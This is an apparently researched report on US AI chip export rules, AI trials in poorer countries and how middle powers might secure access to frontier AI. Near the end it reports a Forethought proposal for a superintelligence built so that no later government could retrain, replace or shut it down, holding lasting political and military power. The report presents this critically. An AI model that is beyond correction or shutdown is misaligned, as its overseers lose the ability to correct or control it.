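The rule measured chips by "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,825. The cap was 790 million TPP per country:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,825 ≈ 49,900 chips

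The same division converts the rule's other limits.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary country cap, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved national operator, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

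A cap of 50,000 H100s was generous for a country that wanted chatbots in its schools and clinics, but tight for one that wanted AI to do a large share of its office work. If each chip, running a large model, handled 1,000 tokens a second, counting both questions and answers, all 50,000 would handle about 4.3 trillion tokens a day. At the light use assumed earlier, 40,000 tokens per person per day, they would serve about 108 million people, or perhaps half as many after allowing for daytime peaks. If each user instead ran software agents that consumed 10 million tokens a day, the same chips would serve only about 430,000 people.

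The chips could also train a model. At 40% of their peak speed, 50,000 H100s in a single cluster would take about two months to perform 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for an advanced model. But many buyers would have shared the quota, and few could have assembled such a cluster.

The cap was measured in processing performance, so a country could not increase its share by waiting for better chips. It would have allowed only about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. But a chip's owner benefits whenever someone finds a more efficient way to run models on it.

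Every country in the middle group had the same cap regardless of its size, as *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, pointed out. India would have had one H100 for every 29,000 people, and Malta one for every 11. A quota per person would have been fairer to India, but the drafters were trying to limit how much computing power could accumulate in any one place outside the favoured group, and a cluster of a given size is as dangerous in a small country as in a large one.

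### Small orders and approved operators

The system was looser than the cap suggests because a buyer could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those chips did not count towards the national total. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of orders fell in this category, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

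The limit applied to a buyer's ultimate parent, so a company could not raise its limit by creating subsidiaries. But 30 unrelated buyers taking the maximum would have matched a whole country's three-year cap in one year. Giving each unrelated buyer its own limit was good for universities, but it also gave smugglers a reason to set up front companies that looked unrelated.

The second exemption was for data-centre operators that the US government had approved. Approval for a single country let an operator install up to 320,000 H100-equivalents there by 2027. This limit was separate from the ordinary national cap and more than six times as large. Worldwide approval was open only to companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 partners. Companies with this approval could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside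 it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could put up to 70,000 of them in Kenya, more than Kenya's entire cap, and no more than 250,000 in the whole middle group. Kenya would then have more computing power on its soil than under its own quota, but the American company would decide who used it.

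Approved operators had to meet the US government's strictest ordinary standard for cloud services, vet their staff and report their chip inventory twice a year. They also needed guards on patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Applicants for single-country approval had to show how they could verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. An operator could lose its approval if the US or the host government withdrew from their agreement.

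### Closed weights and remote services

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Exporting them required a licence, which officials would normally refuse if the recipient was headquartered outside the favoured group. Companies headquartered in the group could still store weights in secure data centres outside it. Open-weight models were exempt. A closed model was also exempt if its training had used less compute than it would take to match the best open model, so the threshold rose as open models improved.

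Using a model as a remote service remained legal. Under the conditions for approved operators, selling access to models through an API or renting out chips for inference was "not prohibited", and would be prohibited only if the government placed equivalent limits on computers in the United States. Operators could fine-tune an advanced model using up to a quarter of the computing that went into its original training, but they needed permission to train a new advanced model for a customer from outside the favoured group.

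A country that had used up its chip quota could therefore have bought as much AI as it could afford from a data centre abroad. In effect, the rule steered the middle group towards metered access and reserved possession of chips and weights for the United States and its closest partners. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic restricted the kind of access that the rule's drafters had left unrestricted.

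### Arguments over the caps

The Biden White House wanted the world's AI to run on American technology and wanted to keep "frontier training at home". It also feared misuse. The preamble to the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (FR Tracker, 2025) cites intelligence and homeland security assessments that advanced AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also says that AI in trustworthy hands could improve healthcare, education and food supplies.

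Quotas for friendly countries make more sense as a measure against smuggling. If only China faces limits, a Chinese buyer can look for a middleman in any of 150 other countries. A cap on each of those countries limits how many chips can reach China through it, even when officials fail to spot the middleman.

When the Trump Commerce Department dropped the rule, it said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) reported that the department was responding to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the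 middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. Anthropic, however, supported the controls and wanted the exemption for small orders reduced.

A public comment published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers need users all over the world because they learn from the resulting data. This is a weak objection to this rule, which allowed remote use and did not restrict open-weight models. Smith's argument is stronger. A government that wants its own data centre will not be satisfied with an API, and it may remember who refused to sell it chips. Still, Chinese chipmakers had much less to offer in 2025, and for most countries a cap of 50,000 H100s was probably far above anything they planned to buy by 2027. Only the few countries with very large plans, such as India and the Gulf states, had real reason to complain.

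### Deals with single governments

The Trump administration replaced the common formula with negotiation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government selects proposals and can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order gave no country a quota or a guaranteed minimum.

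The largest bilateral deal is with the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a one-gigawatt data centre. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, one gigawatt could power about 700,000 of them and five gigawatts about 3.6 million. The finished campus would hold about 70 times as many chips as the diffusion rule's ordinary cap would have allowed the country.

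The Emirates cannot use much of this capacity as it likes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the announcement that American companies would operate the data centres and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. Reuters reported that month on a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. The Emirates also agreed to align its security rules with those of the United States and to prevent chip diversion.

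Actual licences have been smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. This licence alone was well above the old national cap. Deliveries are harder to follow because the companies tend to announce progress in megawatts rather than chip counts.

By December 2026, builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*. Two hundred megawatts is enough to power about 140,000 H100s. But the site is only now entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The rest of the campus may not follow the original plan. Iran had named the campus as a target, and the Emirates was replacing the single site with a network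 of smaller, hardened ones, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*.

G42 hopes to do more than host other companies' machines. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a future export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. If that works, the UAE will meter other countries' access to AI itself, though it will still depend on Washington for new chips.

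Bargaining suited the Emirates, which could offer money, energy and a location close to large markets. Poorer governments have little to offer, but the diffusion rule would at least have given each of them a published chip quota and an expectation that requests within it would be approved.

### Chip export rules in December 2026

Most countries in the former middle group can buy chips more freely now that the quotas are gone. Poland, for instance, has no cap and generally needs no licence. The remaining restrictions mainly apply to China and to countries through which chips might reach it, and they have been both tightened and loosened this year.

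In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of normally refusing them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* sets out the conditions. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory, so China could now be considered for the kind of chip that the diffusion rule had rationed to Poland.

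On May 31 the bureau confirmed that sales of the most advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies require a licence. Chinese companies may have bought such chips without one for as long as 18 months, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), though Trump officials disputed that the gap had existed. The uncertainty arose partly because the government had stopped enforcing the diffusion rule without repealing it, so companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

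The largest change took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the diffusion rule. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one.

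The same rule extends export controls to remote use. The bureau concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A licence is now required if a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The bureau's reasons cover running advanced models as well as training them, so the rule is stricter here than its predecessor, which did not restrict rented inference. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

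(The new text speaks of "super intelligence" chips throughout. An executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence", and the chips are ordinary AI chips.)

Controls on model weights, by contrast, have loosened. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the repeal removed the licence category for model weights, so the United States no longer has a general rule on exporting closed models.

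### Owning chips and renting a model

A chip quota and a service meter both limit how much AI a country can use, but they leave it in very different positions.

| | Chip quota | Service meter |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient can do | Run and adapt any model whose weights it has, and keep its data at home | Use the provider's model on the provider's terms |
| What the recipient must supply | Buildings, electricity, engineers and a model | Money and an internet connection |
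| How the limit is enforced | Licences, inventories and inspections | Automatic checks on each account and request |
| How users evade it | Smuggling, front companies | False identities, resold accounts |
| How fast access can end | New deliveries stop at once, but installed chips keep working | The same day |

The difference in the last row matters most to a government that worries about being cut off. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day the order arrived, but a ministry running a downloaded model on its own H100s would have been unaffected. If the United States stopped supplying the ministry with chips, the ones it already had would still run for years, though they would fail one by one and fall further behind the newest hardware. Some proposals would change this by building meters into the chips.

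Washington still has some control over chips after they are delivered. The November 2026 rule applies when a data centre changes its customers after the original export, even if its current owner had no part in the purchase. The bureau cannot send anyone to shut down a server in another country, so it relies on the threat that the owner may get no more chips and that a government that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions.

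The host country also has some leverage, because it could seize a data centre on its territory. American officials had considered this, since the diffusion rule required a plan against seizure. But the host would get the chips without the provider's engineers and, if the provider had protected the weights properly, without the model.

A quota of 50,000 chips may be worth very little to a country with unreliable electricity and few specialists, while a metered service can reach anyone with a phone. Ownership makes more sense for a government that can run a data centre and has sensitive work that must not be interrupted. The Abu Dhabi campus falls between the two. Its machines are on Emirati soil, but where an American company operates them, an Emirati hospital is still a customer that the company can cut off.

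## What people in poorer countries have done with AI access

Most governments could afford metered access to a small model for their whole population, but it is less clear whether people would gain much from it. Researchers have begun to test this by giving AI to some pupils, clinicians or business owners in poorer countries and comparing them with others without it. The results so far are mixed.

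| Study | AI service | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2023 | Business adviser on WhatsApp | 640 business owners | No average effect detected; weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse |
| Ghana, published 2024 | Maths tutor on WhatsApp | About 500 pupils | Faster progress in maths (p < 0.001) |
| Kenya, January to April 2025 | Checks on clinicians' decisions | 39,849 clinic visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors |
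| Kenya, April to July 2025 | Almost the same tool | 9,691 patients | No significant difference in how often treatment failed |
| Sierra Leone, October to December 2025 | Maths tutor in class | 1,763 pupils | Scores up 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49) |

### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone and Ghana

The best result comes from 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in which 24 randomly chosen maths classes used Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks, while 24 other classes in the same schools carried on as usual. The teacher introduced each topic, pupils worked on it in pairs with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what it had learned. In its tutoring mode, Gemini mostly asked questions and seldom gave the answer.

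The gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Google and Fab AI equate this eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that a typical year of school there adds only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations. The gain equals so many years partly because many pupils learn little in an ordinary year.

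Stronger pupils gained most. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started the same distance below gained about 0.06. The benefit appeared only in grade 8. In grade 7, the classes with Gemini did slightly worse than the others, but a comparison of nine classes with seven is weak evidence that the lessons did harm.

Google was testing its own product, with money from its charitable arm and the Gates Foundation. To limit bias, the researchers registered their plan in advance, and an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. But the comparison classes had neither Gemini nor the new style of lesson with shared devices, so the trial can't show how much of any effect came from the AI. Training doesn't explain the results, because teachers in both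 groups had the same day of it.

*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in Ghana. One group of pupils was given a phone for an hour a week during study hall to practise with Rori, an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp. Their maths improved substantially more than that of pupils who had only the normal classes. This trial has a similar weakness, because the Rori group also had an extra hour of maths each week, so some of the gain may have come from the practice itself. The team, from Oxford University, the school network Rising Academies and the research centre J-PAL North America, called the evaluation preliminary.

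### Clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In early 2025 Penda gave half of these clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic, a tool called AI Consult. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision.

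Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had 108 doctors review the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. When Penda telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

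OpenAI funded this study, chose the doctors and took part in the analysis. The study also judged care from written notes, so a clinician who asked the right questions but didn't write down the answers would look careless. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write things down. The largest drop, 32%, was in history-taking errors, as one would expect if some of the improvement was in the record rather than the care.

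A team led from the KEMRI–Wellcome research programme in Nairobi then ran a trial that measured patient outcomes, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool might have prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused one extra.

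Treatment rarely failed in either group, so the trial could have detected only a large benefit. Finding a modest difference in hospital admissions or deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Fourteen days may also be too short to show the effect of a missed diagnosis. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch signs of an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. A clinician could miss such a defect without the child getting noticeably worse in two weeks.

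Experts did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often. They also judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The expert panel thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Much of the tool's potential benefit may therefore have been lost after it gave its advice.

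The AI cost about four cents a patient. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so the AI would cost the whole network roughly $40 a day. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, although the researchers looked for that saving only after the trial.

### Business advice in Kenya

The oldest of these experiments is the most discouraging. From May to November 2023, researchers from Berkeley and Harvard gave half of 640 Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a standard business guide (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). The owners sold food, farmed or washed cars, among other things, and 80% had never used generative AI, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

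The researchers could not detect any average effect on revenue or profit. But a later version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose to act on different pieces of it.

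This is a concern for anyone who hopes cheap AI will reduce inequality. The weakest business owners need good advice most and may be least able to recognise it. In Sierra Leone, too, the pupils who were already good at maths got most of the benefit, but the weaker pupils did not clearly lose. One possible reason is that a teacher planned the lessons and checked the work, while the business owners were on their own.

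### Older models and narrow jobs

All of these trials used models that are now old. The business owners had GPT-4, the clinicians had GPT-4o, and the pupils in Sierra Leone had Gemini 2.5 Pro and later 3.0 Pro. A newer model would probably give better answers, but in the clinics most of the advice was already good. Penda chose GPT-4o over slower models that reason at length before they answer because clinicians ignore a warning that comes after they have told the patient what to do.

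The AI in these trials helped a person with one task. None of the trials gave a clinic or a business an AI that could do most of a skilled worker's job, such as keeping a firm's accounts for a month or following up with every patient by phone. A country with few engineers might gain far more from such an AI than from a chatbot, or it might lack the money and institutions to build what the AI designed. The existing trials give almost no evidence either way.

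The trials also reached too few people to affect a whole economy. A car wash that gets better advice may take customers from a nearby competitor, in which case giving both businesses the AI adviser would achieve much less than the trial suggests.

No one tested what happens when a provider withdraws the service, but Korom and colleagues have some relevant evidence. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the AI group's first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some errors before the tool pointed them out, and they might keep that skill without it. Penda could also switch providers fairly easily, because AI Consult gives written instructions to a general-purpose model rather than relying on a specially trained one.

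### Who uses AI, country by country

Far more people use AI outside trials. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. That share reached 18.8% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures. The table combines these figures with earlier ones from Microsoft (2026) for 2025 and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026. The "Global North" is broadly the richer countries and the "Global South" the poorer ones.

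| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South has hardly changed. Use in the South is therefore growing at nearly the same proportional rate as in the North, from a lower base. If both keep growing at that rate, the gap in points will widen until the North runs short of new users.

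AI use varies widely across the Global South. *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind* (Davison, 2026) reports that 23.1% of working-age South Africans used generative AI in the first quarter, the highest share in any African country Microsoft measured. In some of the least developed countries, the share is below 10%.

Microsoft estimates these figures from anonymous data on how people use its own products, adjusted for phones, other operating systems and internet access (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025: *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The estimates depend more on these adjustments in countries where few people own a computer. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses it all day.

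Anthropic's data on Claude give a better idea of how much people use AI, though they cover only one company's product. Its index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of one means average use. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. India still ranked second in the world in total use that November, with 5.8% of Claude conversations by Anthropic's count, because it has so many people. High-income countries are the only income group that scores above one, with an average of 2.02, according to the World Bank's *From predictions to practice*.

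Income predicts use closely. Anthropic found that countries with 1% more income per person used Claude 0.7% more. If that held at all income levels, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much. In January 2026 Anthropic saw no evidence that low-use countries were catching up, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. People in the poorest countries used Claude for coursework more than people elsewhere, so many users there are probably students.

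### What limits use besides price

Poorer people can afford less AI, but income is also correlated with many other things that make AI useful. At Penda's clinics, AI Consult cost four cents a patient, and clinicians still ignored much of its advice. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. The difference grew after Penda appointed respected clinicians to coach the others and showed each user how they compared with their peers. An earlier version, which clinicians had to open themselves, was used in only about 60% of visits.

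Schools need similar help. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary take-up of new tools often stays at around 5%, whereas 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes completed the 12 hours the researchers asked for. The charity EducAid placed a staff member in each of the 12 schools to charge the devices and fix technical problems. That is about one for every 73 pupils using Gemini, and few education ministries could pay for that nationwide. If a government gave every citizen an allowance of free tokens without such support, most of the tokens might go unused.

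Estonia's AI Leap shows how a government can buy AI access and plan for teachers at the same time, though Estonia is a rich country with good internet. Under the plan announced in February 2025, the public–private programme would supply secondary schools with ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, starting that September with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and 3,000 teachers. Sierra Leone is short of qualified teachers, particularly in rural areas, so it would struggle to copy the teacher part of the plan even if someone else paid for the AI.

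People in countries whose main languages supply little text for training AI, such as Malawi and Laos, use it less than income and internet access would predict, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to improvements in how AI handles Asian languages, with South Korea, Thailand and Japan among the countries with the largest gains. Teachers in Sierra Leone also raised poor reading as a problem, but pupils there who read English badly did not gain detectably less from Gemini than those who read it well, perhaps because they worked in pairs.

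Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack at least one of the basics needed to use AI: electricity, an internet connection or a computing device. Even in Penda's well-equipped clinics, AI Consult became too slow to be useful when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

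The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak data, management and institutions to the list of obstacles. It advises developing countries to focus on "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs. Penda's history supports this up to a point. In 2019 and 2020, before it used any AI, the company put simple decision trees into its patient records to remind clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Adherence to the guidelines rose from 40% to more than 90% within a year, though other improvements were under way at the same time. The decision trees could not cover the full range of illnesses patients brought in, so Penda turned to a language model.

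## How countries without a frontier lab could secure access or do without it

A network of clinics can do useful work with an old, cheap model, but a government that has to defend a power grid may need the newest one. Since the June 2026 cut-off, that government can't assume that Washington will let an American company sell it the model. It could make it too damaging for the United States to cut off access, build a frontier model jointly with other countries, or download a model and run it domestically. Realistically, most countries can only download one. Middle powers, which have real economic or industrial weight but no frontier lab, can attempt all three.

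### Chips in exchange for access

In a 2026 essay, Forethought proposes that middle powers use their place in the chip industry as leverage. It has mainly liberal democracies in mind: Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It expects that, by default, American companies will build superintelligence under American law and leave everyone else far behind. But it argues that China might build it first, and that the United States needs its allies to prevent that. Forethought wants the allies to help and to demand access in return. They would buy frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

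The allies' goods are hard to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them.

Forethought thinks guaranteed access might be enough to keep middle powers economically relevant, even if they never build a frontier model. AI earns little by itself. To profit from a better model, a drug company also needs laboratories, trial patients and a name doctors trust, and a carmaker needs factories and suppliers. Economists call these complementary inputs, and most of them are outside the United States. If AI companies keep only a small part of the value their models create, most of the gain goes to the owners of these inputs, and therefore outside the United States.

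How much other countries gain from AI depends heavily on how much the AI companies keep. Suppose AI adds $1 trillion a year to the world economy, and that the United States, which has about a quarter of world output, also has a quarter of the complementary inputs. If AI companies keep 20% of the $1 trillion, the other $800 billion goes to the owners of those inputs, including $600 billion to owners outside the United States. If the companies keep 80%, owners outside the United States get only $150 billion.

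Forethought gives two reasons to expect something closer to the first case. Producers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction of the value, and several AI companies with similar products may undercut each other. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast, which fits this. But the argument depends on AI continuing to need complementary inputs that other countries have. Forethought lists expert knowledge and human labour among these inputs, and superintelligence with good robots could replace much of both. "Outside the United States" also includes China. A country with few factories or trusted brands would get little of the gain even with perfect access.

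### The threat to supply China

Forethought suggests several mild ways to secure access. Middle powers could host data centres for American companies in return for a guarantee, buy large stakes in those companies once they go public, support US foreign policy, or use so much American AI that a cut-off would cost the sellers dearly. All are worth trying, but most would mainly influence the companies. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep its foreign customers, but the Commerce Department stopped it. Heavy use also makes a cut-off more damaging to the customer, so it may give Washington more leverage than it gives the ally.

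Chips are different because the US government itself wants them. But a threat to withhold them is weak if the ally has no other supplier of frontier AI. An ally that stopped selling chipmaking equipment to American buyers would lose the revenue and still have no frontier AI, so Washington could refuse to negotiate and wait. Forethought proposes making China a real alternative. If China offered frontier AI in exchange for chips and equipment, the ally could carry out its threat and still get frontier AI, while the United States would lose supplies and its main rival would gain them. Forethought admits that such a threat is well outside what politicians are now willing to discuss, but hopes this will change as more governments recognise what powerful AI means for their security.

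I doubt that most of these countries could make the threat believable.

 

Taiwan makes the chips, but it can hardly side with China, which claims its territory. Japan and South Korea rely on the American troops they host. The Netherlands has less to fear from China, but ASML makes part of its machines in California, and the US government claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The United States could also offer one supplier a separate deal, which would leave the group with much less to withhold.

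Retaliation is the more immediate danger. Washington's obvious first response to a chip threat would be to withdraw the AI access it was meant to protect. It could also add tariffs or cast doubt on its defence commitments. Even a successful threat could do harm, because sending advanced equipment to China would make the AI race closer. A Forethought piece, whose author lives in Britain and admits to bias, lists war, extreme competition and greater difficulty controlling bioweapons among the drawbacks of a world with more strong powers.

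A less provocative arrangement would link chip supply to AI access in ordinary contracts, so that each quarter's chip deliveries secured the next quarter's access. No one would have to mention China, and neither side would have to trust the other for more than a few months.

### Off-switches on American data centres

Short contracts work only while each side needs the other. Once the United States has superintelligence, it may be able to make everything it now buys from its allies, leaving them nothing to withhold. An ally that expects this has less reason to deliver chips today.

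Forethought proposes giving allies kill switches on American data centres, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. If the United States withdrew access, allies could destroy the machines. This is a much stronger threat than a chip embargo. If American computing power were set to double over the next year, a complete embargo would leave the country with half of what it would have had, while a working switch could also destroy the chips it already owned. A related idea is to put data centres where other countries could easily attack them, such as in space.

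The United States would have to accept the switches while it still needed its allies, and be unable to remove them afterwards, even with a superintelligence to help. The switches would have to cover nearly all of its large data centres, including any secret ones. Hackers or a hostile state might take control of a switch, and an ally could use one for blackmail over something unrelated to AI.

An ally might also not dare to use a kill switch that destroyed American data centres, because doing so would look like an act of war and would wreck the service the ally wanted back. A switch that paused the chips would be a more believable threat, since the ally could reverse it once access returned. Forethought regards kill switches as a late step, for when governments fully understand AI's strategic importance.

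As a fallback if the bargain fails, Forethought proposes that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to help subjugate other countries. Americans could still become as rich as they liked. But the promise would bind only if no later American government could retrain the AI, replace it or shut it down, which means permanently giving the AI a good deal of political and military power. Forethought concedes that this might seem insane to the United States. The arrangement would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge whether any group of people and other AIs could ever overpower the system, a question Forethought compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

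The allies' leverage will probably be greatest in the next few years, so Forethought wants them to start with smaller demands now, such as seeing the specifications of AI that the US government uses. A chips-for-access deal could plausibly protect them during that period, but nobody has yet described a convincing way to make it last much longer.

### A model built by several countries

Forethought advises middle powers against building their own frontier models because it thinks they would find it very hard to catch up. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, disagrees, arguing that mid-sized economies could reach the frontier together, though probably not separately. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the plan in November 2025, and its 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

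Countries have more reason to pool money for training than for inference. Training a model costs the same whether it serves one country or twenty, so sharing the cost makes it much easier to afford. Inference costs rise with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own.

The partners would start far behind in hardware. Using Epoch AI's data on known computing clusters, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. If those 79,000 could work as a single cluster at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 37 days, enough to train a serious model. But American companies had nearly 14 times as much hardware, which they could also use for experiments, failed attempts and the next generation of models.

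The EU planned to add five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips, and Germany's Jupiter supercomputer already had 24,000. Most of these chips come from American companies, as the blueprint acknowledges, so the partnership would remain exposed to US export controls. A partnership that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could at least use equipment that American companies need as leverage when negotiating chip deliveries.

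Abecassis and colleagues project the costs by assuming that past trends continue, so that the price of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year and the price of a leading cluster grows 1.9-fold a year.

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

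Ten countries could split the 2028 cluster for about $2 billion each, which is well within their means. But the table covers the cost of only one run and one cluster, and staying at the frontier requires several runs a year and a steady supply of new hardware. The projections may also be much too low. The blueprint cites a forecast that clusters will cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028, or at least $10 billion for each of the ten countries. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

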